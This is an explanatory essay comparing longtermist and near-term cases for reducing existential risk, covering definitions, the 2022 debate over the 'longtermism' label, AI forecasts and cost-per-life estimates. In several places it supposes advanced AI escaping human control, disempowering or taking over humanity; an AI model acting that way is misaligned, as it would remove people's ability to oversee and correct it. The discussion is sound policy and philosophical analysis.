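# Longtermist and Near-Term Framings of Existential Risk

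## What the two framings claim

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Much of the writing on it concerns nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People give two main reasons for working on these risks, funding that work or passing laws to reduce them. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, begins with both. The first is that a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster could kill billions of people. The second is that such a disaster could also end humanity, or end civilization for good, and then an enormous number of people who might have led happy lives would never exist.

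The near-term framing counts only harm to people alive now, or to them and their children. The longtermist framing bases the case for reducing existential risk on the lives and achievements of future generations. A person can accept both reasons, so the choice between framings is mainly about which reason the audience must accept for the case to succeed.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

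The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. His later, familiar definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), is a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the chance that it will happen.

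Bostrom defines existential risk by sorting risks along two scales. Scope runs from one person to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are at the top of both scales, but an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Ord accordingly distinguishes three kinds: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a dystopia in which civilization survives but can never leave a terrible state.

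Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is *premature*. She adds that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other intelligent and sentient beings take over and live well. This exception depends on impartiality. If the successors took over by killing everyone now alive, a near-term framing would still count that as a catastrophe.

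A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity later recovers. Writers set very different thresholds for it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, as quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), counts 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as enough, rules out 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars, and leaves the range between vague. Shulman and Thornley require at least 5 billion deaths. A bad influenza pandemic could meet the lower threshold and fall far short of the higher one, so a probability estimated under one definition doesn't apply to another.

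The three concepts come apart in cases like these:

| Event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war and famine kill 5 billion people, and civilization recovers some thousands of years later | No | No | Yes |
| War leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns | No | Yes | Yes |
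| A totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world with little bloodshed | No | Yes | No |
| Technology stops advancing forever, at a level somewhat above today's | No | Yes | No |

The bottom row, Bostrom's "plateauing", shows that his concept of existential risk extends well beyond mass death. People alive now might do rather well in that world, so an advocate who counts only present people has little to say against it. If it is a catastrophe, it is because of what later generations never get. The permanent dictatorship, by contrast, would harm people alive now, though a warning about their deaths would describe that harm badly.

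Since December 2022, the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code has defined "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which leaves out collapse and dystopia. In the same statute, "global catastrophic risk" covers events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, with no minimum death toll. An advocate who uses Ord's sense of "existential risk" when lobbying Congress is therefore asking for something broader than the statutory term.

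### Longtermism and strong longtermism

William MacAskill, a philosopher associated with the effective altruism movement, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. In a later reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he described longtermism as the view that safeguarding future generations' interests should be *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it should be *the* key moral priority.

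In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) says he originally defined the term as roughly the strong view, on which effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of what we do today. He later used the unmodified word for the weaker claim, for two reasons. He guessed that most people would find it attractive to treat the long-run future as one important priority, whereas even proponents of the strong view find that view unintuitive. He also thought that most of the practical gain would come if the public accepted and acted on the weaker claim. He modelled this usage on environmentalism, since an environmentalist thinks that protecting the environment is important but need not think that it always comes first.

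MacAskill coined the term "longtermism" because people had been describing the whole cluster of views as an interest in "x-risk reduction", which he thought was inaccurate. Someone could care about existential risk without caring much about the long term, if extinction risk is high this century and we can do a lot to reduce it. MacAskill set out this near-term framing in 2019. Someone could also care about the long term and work on something other than existential risk, such as changing people's values or reforming political institutions before they become hard to change.

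MacAskill and Hilary Greaves also developed a more exact formulation of strong longtermism. The slogan about "the most important determinant of value" doesn't account for cases where most of the value of our actions lies in the far future but all our options have about the same far-future effects. In such cases, a sensible person would choose by comparing near-term effects. Greaves and MacAskill therefore compare options directly. They claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option (judged by what one can expect beforehand) is among a fairly small group whose effects on the very long-run future are best. "Very long-run" means everything after some distant date, say 1,000 years from now. Someone who accepts this claim can first compare the options' effects after that date, then use nearer effects to choose among the few that do about equally well.

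How much future generations matter depends partly on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Someone who holds this view will think extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but may see no further loss in the fact that later generations are never born.

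On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so adding happy people is good. Greaves observes that this view quite naturally implies that premature extinction is enormously bad, since extinction removes all the well-being later people would have had.

Neither framing depends on any one of these theories. A believer in the total view can sincerely give a finance minister the near-term reason, since the deaths of billions are bad on the total view too. The longtermist framing also doesn't require the total view. Greaves notes that some philosophers find extinction enormously bad for reasons unrelated to adding up well-being.

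### Justification, priorities and persuasion

Disputes about the two framings tend to conflate what justifies work on existential risk, whether that justification changes what anyone does, and which words persuade people.

Two colleagues at a foundation might both approve a grant for a pandemic early-warning system, one for the sake of the generations who could live over the next million years and the other because he wants his daughter to live to forty. Suppose they then receive a proposal for a refuge that would help civilization recover from a future catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley give refuges as their main example of a good that does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-term prospects. The father has much less reason to approve this grant, so the colleagues' disagreement now affects where the money goes. Whether either argument would persuade donors is a separate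 question. Donors might be unmoved by the million-year argument even if it is sound, and moved by an argument about their children even if it leaves out most of what is at stake.

Each question calls for different evidence. Philosophical argument can support or undermine a justification. Finding out whether it changes priorities requires comparing the costs and effects of actual projects. Surveys and experiments can test whether it persuades people, and the results may vary by audience. In April 2022, Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, distinguished persuasion from justification when it described Alexander's worry that "longtermism" might be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy.

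### When a disaster strikes and how long its effects last

The "near-term" in "near-term framing" describes whose interests count, not when the disaster comes, so a longtermist can be entirely occupied with what might happen in the next ten years.

The date of a disaster and the duration of its effects can vary separately. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone in 2035 would happen soon, and its effects would never end. A nuclear war in the same year might kill billions through blast and famine, with smoke from burning cities taking years to clear, but humanity might still recover. The two disasters would be about equally bad for most of the people they killed, but they would differ in what came afterwards, where most of the stakes lie under the longtermist framing.

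Ord's main concern about climate change is that actions now might all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later. His estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years therefore includes catastrophes that pass the point of no return in that time, even if their worst effects come later. This matters for near-term arguments that use his figures, because a catastrophe can fall "within 100 years" in Ord's sense and kill nobody who is alive today.

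Ord defines existential risk in terms of the long-term future. Under his definition, a war that kills half the world is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuild, but a bloodless and permanent dictatorship is. Some people who dislike the term "longtermism" prefer "existential risk" because they think it sounds more urgent and asks less of the listener, but that term still refers to the long-term future. The real contrast is between both terms and a blunter message, which Alexander phrases as "you and everyone you know might die".

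That message is about dying soon in a very large disaster, for which "global catastrophe" is arguably the better technical term. Your own stake in a pandemic is much the same whether it kills 5 billion people or everyone. But many listeners will take "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, as MacAskill complained in 2019, so the phrase may work well as a slogan for the near-term case. An advocate who quotes a probability still has to check whether it is for extinction, lost potential, or mass death.

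### How the debate developed

Both framings are older than the word "longtermism". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many lives the future could hold. Shulman and Thornley cite *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American judge Richard Posner, as a precedent for their cost-benefit argument. They also credit Seth Baum with arguing in 2015 that one can motivate more effort against catastrophes without appealing to the far future.

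MacAskill's term followed in 2017, his post on its definition in July 2019, and Ord's book in 2020. The word reached a wide public in 2022. Alexander's post had appeared by April, and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August. *'Longtermism'* (Steele, 2022) describes the heavy media coverage and the endorsement from Elon Musk that accompanied the book. Doubts about the label have continued. In December 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, asked what new and workable projects the idea had produced since 2017.

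Since 2023, some of the argument has moved into papers that calculate what people alive today stand to gain. Shulman and Thornley asked what a government should spend to protect its own citizens, and in 2026 Bostrom asked when people alive today should accept a dangerous technology that could also extend their lives.

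## The proposal to drop the longtermist label, and the reply

In 2022 three writers who took existential risk seriously argued that advocates for reducing it should stop leading with longtermism. They were addressing the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and had come to put a lot of money into reducing these risks. The writers thought advocates could warn people of a danger in their own lifetimes without longtermism as an extra premise, though none of them claimed longtermism was false.

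### The argument of 2022

Put together, their case runs roughly like this:

1. There is a real chance that advanced AI or an engineered disease will kill everyone, or nearly everyone, within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. Almost any moral view gives people strong reason to prevent this, whatever it implies about future generations.
3. Someone who also counts future generations will rarely act differently as a result.
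4. Longtermism is controversial, and some people who would accept 1 and 2 will stop listening if they hear about it first.
5. So advocates speaking to newcomers should argue for the danger and leave longtermism out.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, did most to defend the first two premises. He thinks either of two probabilities is enough to support most of what the movement recommends: at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime, or at least a 0.1% chance that a biological disaster does. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so he expects most reasonable moral views to agree with those recommendations. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty. He offered 0.1% as a plausible lower bound for biological disasters, a field he knew less well.

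Nanda's own case supports his argument. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives people alive today more weight than people in the distant future. Yet he works full-time on AI risk, and he thinks these disagreements with other effective altruists have basically no important implications for what he does.

He admits that both probabilities sound strange and that a newcomer should be sceptical of them. This is why he cuts everything else. A listener who has to accept several strange claims in a row could reject any of them, so the advocate should make as few as possible. He also doesn't think the listener needs a theory of expected value, because people already insist that bridges and planes be much safer than one failure in a thousand.

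Nanda's thresholds cover only how likely a disaster is, but a person deciding where to give money or spend a career also needs to know how much that money or work would reduce the chance. He allows that someone could accept his argument and still reasonably think that global poverty, climate change or factory farming is a bigger problem. In that case, the two probabilities show that existential risks matter a great deal, but not that they should come first.

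Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, published on 6 April 2022, added the premises about action and audience. Alexander had noticed the longtermist label spreading in the names of the movement's funds and the publicity for MacAskill's forthcoming book. The usual pitch opened with the claim that your descendants in the year 30,000 might matter exactly as much as you do. He thought this was an inefficient way to warn people about something that could kill them by middle age. The biosecurity and nuclear projects that the longtermist funds supported were typically meant to prevent a pandemic or a war in the next 10 to 30 years.

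He thought the two framings rarely recommend different things, and that the differences seldom affect practice. A longtermist might put more money into a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries, or into slow work on civilization's values. But most of the longtermists he knew expected advanced technology to end or transform civilization within about a hundred years. They were trying to influence that outcome, and so was anyone planning carefully for the next century. To make the framings disagree about poverty and war, he had to imagine a donor who was certain to lift a billion people out of poverty, an option he thought almost never existed.

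The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar view after reading MacAskill's book. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* he observes that effective altruism began as a challenge to people's values. Nobody disputes that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, so asking a donor to fund bed nets there instead of a Baltimore aquarium is asking her to care about different things. The warning about AI is a very contentious claim of fact, but anyone who believes it will want to act. Yglesias imagines researchers on a bed-net programme who discover a malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. They would need to persuade the public that the parasite was real, but the public wouldn't need to share the outlook that had led the researchers to study malaria.

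The example works because the parasite is *very likely* to kill everyone. If the chance were one in a thousand, many people would reasonably ask what else the money could do, and their answer might depend on whether they counted future generations. A commenter on Alexander's post argued that for a longtermist, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 30 years would still be an extremely important problem, perhaps the most important one, whereas the warning about you and everyone you know needs odds of around 1% or higher. The commenter also thought the arguments for such high odds were brittle. Dropping longtermism therefore removes a disputed moral premise, but the case then depends more on the probability of catastrophe, which is also disputed.

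The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated costs per life saved and concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people. Yglesias replied that ranking causes is "a little bit fake". He writes five columns a week, and few of them concern AI because repeating himself would help nobody, yet he believes he is doing almost everything he can about the problem. He writes more about pandemics because he has more to propose. Lifland accepted the point for a columnist but not for someone choosing a career, and Yglesias agreed that his reasoning didn't cover career choice.

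### Two readings of "longtermism"

Lifland also explained why the word "longtermist" confuses people. It can suggest a focus on influencing events far in the future, or a focus on the long-term effects of events that may be quite near. Longtermists mean the second, but newcomers tend to picture the first and imagine convoluted schemes to change something a century or more away.

Suppose a longtermist works on AI because she thinks it may seize control within 15 years. A listener who thinks "longtermist" refers to distant events may object, as Alexander expected people to, that nobody can foresee the consequences of their actions thousands of years from now. That objection has much less force against her position. She has to judge whether her work makes a takeover in the next 15 years less likely, and whether a takeover would be permanent. She also has to believe that the future she is protecting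 would on balance be worth having, but she doesn't have to predict anything else that far ahead.

The charge of confusion is a fair complaint about the word "longtermist", but it doesn't show that the idea is unnecessary. Lifland agreed that the label had a branding problem but thought the idea might be indispensable. He suggested introducing the risks first, saying plainly that many of them are near, and then explaining that part of the reason to prioritize them is the long future humanity could have if it avoids them. He also recommended comparisons with climate change, which people already worry about partly for the sake of later generations.

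The alternative term, "existential risk," confuses people too. MacAskill complained in 2019 that listeners take it to mean extinction risk. He also corrected an essay on existential risk that had treated a 20% near-term risk as an 80% chance of survival.

### How near the danger looks in 2026

Alexander took his dates from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. By the time Yglesias wrote, later in 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

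Forecasts made in 2026 are still far apart. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, and neither forecast is about quite the same thing as Cotra's. But someone who was 30 when Alexander's post appeared will be 58 in 2050, so on either forecast powerful AI is likely to arrive within their lifetime.

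Besides a date for powerful AI, Alexander's warning assumes that the technology might escape human control and that people would die as a result. MacAskill has since questioned how likely the second is to follow from the first. In a May 2026 comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he put the chance that the human species lasts beyond 2100, if AI disempowers humanity, at more than 50% and perhaps 80%. He thinks even a slight motive to keep some humans alive would be enough, because doing so would use a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources.

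Other commenters disagreed. One thought there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction, and another found it more plausible that a takeover would kill either under 5% of people or over 95% than something in between. MacAskill's estimate is also about the survival of the species, which could continue even if most people died. Someone worried about their own family can take little comfort from it, but it does mean that an advocate can't assume losing control of AI would lead to extinction.

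### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill answered Alexander around the time *What We Owe the Future* came out. He thought that "existential risk" and "longtermism" both deserved more recognition, and that advocates should try both because different people respond to different messages. He read early message tests as showing that the two did about equally well. But he leaned towards longtermism, and his reply focused mainly on what happens after people have been persuaded.

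MacAskill argued that advocates should promote goals rather than means, because the best means can change with new technology, wars or research findings. People who share the goal will then switch to a better project, which people who have only learned to value the old project may not do. He gave two examples of campaigns that went wrong in this way. Telling people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which does not serve the goal of helping animals. Opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hostile to what he considers one of the best clean technologies.

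MacAskill also thought people should promote the ideas they hold most robustly, meaning those they are least likely to abandon in the next ten years. A movement that recruits on a speculative claim may waste a decade or do harm. He was surer of longtermism, in its weaker form, than of any particular forecast about AI.

The implications of both principles depend on who is speaking. For MacAskill, reducing extinction risk is a means to a good long-run future. For Nanda, who mainly wants people alive today not to die, it is nearly the goal itself, so he can follow MacAskill's rule without ever mentioning longtermism. MacAskill allowed for something similar when discussing robustness, remarking that many people are probably more confident that transformative AI is a huge and neglected issue than they are about longtermism. MacAskill's argument is strongest against longtermists who use the near-term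 case because it persuades more people.

MacAskill said "maybe" to Alexander's claim that the two framings recommend the same things, but personally doubted it. He said that even if they did in 2022, this was very fragile, because it could change as more money and attention reached the field or as the evidence shifted. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

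He then described three ways in which promoting only existential risk could go wrong:

- Advocates would neglect other ways of improving the long-run future. People might solve the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, and then use AI to lock in poor values. MacAskill thought that a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way.
- Some listeners would learn how powerful AI could be, judge the danger small beside what they personally stood to gain, and push for faster development.
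- AI progress might slow for a decade, so that the near-term danger no longer looked high. Recruits who had come because of that danger would drift off to other things, and the people who had raised the alarm would lose credibility.

The slowdown hasn't happened. In 2026, Hutchinson described AI progress as continuous and medium-fast. The worry about neglecting other ways to improve the future has become more important, at least to MacAskill, whose later work is largely about it.

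Nanda replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI risk anyway. Longtermism doesn't make those arguments easier to assess, and a person who accepts them hardly needs it. If the aim is to get people working on AI, marketing longtermism first is "strictly harder". He knew of very few people who accepted the standard arguments about AI but chose another problem because they didn't care about future people. He worried more about losing people who agreed about the danger but heard it presented as a philosophical puzzle about 10<sup>30</sup> people who don't exist yet. He limited his claim to recruiting people for careers in AI safety and set aside broader attempts to change society's values.

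This seems right about people who already find the AI arguments convincing. But "strictly harder" goes too far for everyone else, because longtermism may affect how willing they are to listen to those arguments. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy an immense future has reason to investigate even a small chance of it, which someone who counts only present lives may dismiss. Another commenter on Alexander's post, who often talked to newcomers, found them readier to take the basic ideas of longtermism seriously than the idea that AI might personally kill them. That is one person's impression, but it is evidence about the people whose reactions are in dispute.

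### Which of Alexander's claims concern truth

Alexander moves quickly between what is true and what will convince people. The table separates the two.

| Alexander's claim | Concerns | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI, pandemics or nuclear war may kill people alive today within decades | Truth | Forecasts and arguments about each danger |
| Longtermists and careful planners for the next century rarely disagree about what to do | Truth | Comparing the projects that each would fund |
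| Warning people of their own deaths is a more efficient way to win concern than discussing the year 30,000 | Persuasion | Experiments with different audiences |
| Talking about risk heads off the complaint that advocates ignore people suffering now | Persuasion | What critics say after hearing each message |

Alexander expressly set aside whether longtermism itself was true, and said that philosophers whose real motive it is should say so.

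Alexander's argument depends largely on his claim that the two framings rarely lead to different priorities. If he is right, an advocate can give whichever reason works best and the same projects will receive support. Otherwise, a longtermist who recruits people with the near-term reason may find them backing different projects from the ones she had in mind, and some will feel that she misled them. Lifland thought that a pitch that never mentions future generations is to some extent dishonest when the speaker's own priorities depend on them. In the exchange that followed, Alexander wrote that he was a longtermist only in thinking that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland pointed out that the original post hadn't included this.

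Nanda also softened his position. Discussing his post with critics, he said he was convinced that extinction would be ten times worse than a temporary collapse of civilization, though maybe not ten billion times worse. He would be happy for introductory courses to keep some material on longtermism, provided it came after the material on risk and made clear that people could work on the risks without accepting longtermism. This is much milder than calling the topic an unnecessary distraction, and close to what Lifland recommended.

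### How the positions have moved since

Claire Zabel supported the case for leading with risk in *EA and Longtermism* (2023). She ran a team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this work, that tried to bring more longtermist effective altruists into the field. She wrote the piece as a memo in July 2022 and published it in June 2023, by which time she held most of its conclusions more strongly. She wrote that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a "crux" for working on existential risk, meaning a belief that would reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong.

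Zabel thought the older approach had made sense when the dangers seemed remote, because people then needed unusual moral views to care about them. Since then AI had advanced visibly, more credible people had raised the alarm, and COVID-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a pandemic. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to the field, and doubted they would decide that the best way to recruit people against an imminent danger was to teach them moral philosophy first. She also felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk, a concern about honesty that was the opposite of Lifland's.

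Her strongest counterargument to her own proposal was that in 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk whom the existential-risk frame alone had drawn in, though this seemed less true to her by 2023. This evidence is hard to interpret, because the movement had spent most of a decade recruiting through its own ideas. She proposed moving a medium-sized share of recruitment effort to the existential-risk frame for a few years, while keeping the words "longtermism" and "effective altruism" wherever they were the best terms for what someone meant. She also accepted that the goals might diverge one day, for instance if the welfare of digital minds came to seem more important than preventing AI from escaping human control.

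Replying to Zabel, OllieBase illustrated MacAskill's point about goals by imagining that effective altruists in the early 2010s had settled on a simple pitch, that some charities are extraordinarily effective and people should donate to them, and had stopped teaching the reasoning behind it. The movement might then have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Nanda had listed a similar danger among his caveats.

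*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) reported that, over about six months, effective altruist groups had already begun to justify their work by global catastrophic risk and to say less about longtermism. Open Philanthropy had renamed Zabel's team. Barnes was mildly against the change. He thought it might bring in more resources but harm longtermist projects that don't address catastrophes and weaken the community's reasoning.

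*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a later restatement of the 2022 case, concedes part of this. It maintains that nobody needs longtermism to treat existential risk as a top priority, but grants that people plausibly do need it for work on making the far future better, rather than just securing it. In the comments on the post, its author agreed that "not necessary" doesn't mean "not relevant", since longtermism clearly affects how a funder ranks existential risks against lesser catastrophes. One commenter predicted that the framings would agree for perhaps a few decades. Governments and other institutions now neglect even the risks that threaten their own people, so there is plenty of cheap work that both framings favour. Once that work is done, longtermists will have to turn to projects that only they have reason to support.

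MacAskill has moved away from "existential risk" as a summary of what matters. His *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) introduced a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, which suggest that a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that even a committed longtermist shouldn't aim solely at preventing existential catastrophe. It describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the future permanently more authoritarian and 5% less valuable. A certain 95% of the future's value is worse than a 99% chance of all of it, but a rule of minimizing existential risk would still recommend the government.

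In his May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event before 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization. On this view, there will almost certainly be a future, so AI safety is about who guides it. He also reported a survey from a summit on existential security that February, in which respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as their top priority, ahead of misaligned AI, with biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative.

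This looks like the fragility he had predicted, since many longtermists now care less about the event at the centre of the near-term warning. But the two framings may still align in practice, because a small group that used AI to seize power would harm people alive today as well as their descendants. Hutchinson notes that many people whose values don't extend to the very distant future find this danger more plausible than extinction. She suspects that longtermists may have come to emphasize it partly because of this wide appeal, and she isn't sure that is a good reason.

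## Counting only people alive now: the cost of saving a life

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk needs to know how many deaths her money would prevent, and whether it would prevent more elsewhere. If she counts only people alive now, the obvious alternative is a charity that prevents malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell, a research organization that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, rates the evidence for malaria nets and preventive medicine as exceptionally strong.

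### The formula

The cost of saving a life by reducing the risk of extinction is:

**cost per life = money spent ÷ (people alive × risk × relative reduction in the risk)**

Suppose a disease has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, or 160 million expected deaths. A programme costing $1 billion would cut the risk by one hundredth, from 2% to 1.98%. It would prevent 1.6 million expected deaths, at $625 each. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes. The programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise it would save nobody, because the disease would never appear or would kill everyone anyway.

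Alexander used this reasoning in 2022 to test whether the two framings conflict. With roughly 7 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves about 7,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through the kind of charity GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million. If the same $30 million could be spent on the one-in-a-million chance, a donor who counts only present lives would value both options equally, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance of preventing extinction. Alexander doubted that real donors face this choice. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

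In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) questioned both points. He noted that $30 million for one chance in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A proposed fund for existential risk was meant to buy that reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's supposedly unrealistic price was only three times the top of that range, a difference well within the error of such estimates. Lifland also thought that very small probabilities are unavoidable, since a single day of work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million.

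GiveWell's cost estimates have changed only a little since then. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets, based on grants made from 2022 to 2024. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 expected lives. Saving that many with nets would cost $4.4 billion, if nets stayed at $5,500 per life. A project that achieves the same reduction for less would therefore save lives more cheaply than nets, before the corrections below.

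### Lewis's estimate of 2018

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, set out to test a common assumption, that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only if the total view is true. He counted years of life, which gives more weight to the death of a child than to the death of an old person. His calculation runs as follows:

1. There are 7.6 billion people alive, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the average person has 32.5 years left.
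2. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 247 billion years of life.
3. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, which makes it 0.01% in any one year.
4. Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by one hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. Lewis borrowed this price loosely from work on biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.
5. The reduction is one in a million. Multiplied by 247 billion, it saves about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 each.

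Lewis's own results differ slightly because he entered ranges instead of single numbers for some inputs. He estimated that an average of about 330,000 life-years would be saved, at a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year, well below his headline figure of $9,200. This is probably because he averaged the cost per life-year over the possible outcomes, rather than dividing the cost by the average number of life-years saved. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 1 million. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $1,000, which averages $5,500. But the expected number of life-years saved is 550,000, at about $1,800 each. A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the second method, so the $9,200 may make reducing extinction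 risk look about three times too expensive.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but probably not the best one. He noted that $10,000 per life-year compares well with what rich countries pay for healthcare at the margin, but badly with the best global health programmes. According to a comment on *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, GiveWell treats a life saved as about 40 extra years. At that rate, nets that save a life for $5,500 would cost about $140 per life-year, far below even the $3,000.

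He also thought people should be suspicious if a cause promoted for the sake of future generations turned out to be the best one even for people who ignore those generations. But he didn't rule it out. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is much higher than 1%, or knows of cheaper ways to prevent it, could reasonably put preventing it first.

Other people had done similar calculations with very different results. A commenter on Lewis's post described a model built at the Centre for Effective Altruism, in which extinction would mean losing 245 billion years of healthy life, almost the same as Lewis's total. The model put the risk at 7% by 2050 and assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower it to 6%, an effect that had sounded reasonable. At £50,000 per researcher per year, the work would cost £5 billion, or about £2 per year of healthy life. The commenter no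 longer believed this estimate and thought the true cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

Lewis's mean price is thousands of times higher than £2, though both calculations use nearly the same value for the lives of present people. They use different estimates of the probability of extinction and the cost of reducing it. People who agree completely about population ethics could therefore still disagree about whether to fund this work.

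### Lifland's comparison of 2022

Lifland doubted that people who ignore future generations and people who count them equally should end up working on the same thing, so he compared several causes by the cost of saving a life now. His main estimates were these:

| Cause | Inputs | Cost per life, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $100 million a year for 30 years cuts a 10% risk by one hundredth | $375 |
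| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities | $450 |
| Engineered disease, as first computed | $250 billion cuts a 3% risk by one hundredth | $104,167 |
| Engineered disease, after adjustment | About 100 times cheaper than first computed | $1,000 |
| Malaria nets and similar programmes | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

The 10% and 3% probabilities are Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. The cost figure for AI comes from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which had estimated several years earlier that spending another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland wasn't sure how long the spending was meant to last, so he assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion to save 8 million lives in expectation.

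For engineered disease, Lifland took the $250 billion from a paper that called its estimate conservative. The result is close to the figure of about $130,000 per life that Lewis's inputs imply if one counts lives instead of years. Lifland then reasoned that a more optimistic figure might be 10 to 100 times lower, and chose the optimistic end because work against the worst pandemics would probably also prevent deaths in smaller ones.

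Preventing engineered disease saves more lives per dollar than malaria nets only with that adjustment. Without it, nets save about 23 times as many. The reasoning behind the adjustment is sound, but only up to a point. One commenter gave the example of vaccine platforms, which could help against a disease that threatens everyone and had already helped against COVID-19, where vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives. But a donor who mainly wants to prevent ordinary pandemics might do better to fund work aimed at those, so the extra lives don't necessarily favour projects designed for the very worst case.

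Lifland also listed a price of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk in general, which he derived from the proposed fund. A critic objected that this was only what the fund was willing to pay. Proposing that GiveWell back programmes that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such programmes exist. Linch, who had proposed the fund, replied that the price could still be realistic, but admitted that much of his thinking on it came from one afternoon, whereas GiveWell's estimates had taken years of work. He thought the main question was how heavily to penalize an estimate for lack of rigour. He also conceded that some of the projects he had in mind would help civilization recover after most people had died, so the formula shouldn't credit them with saving 8 billion lives.

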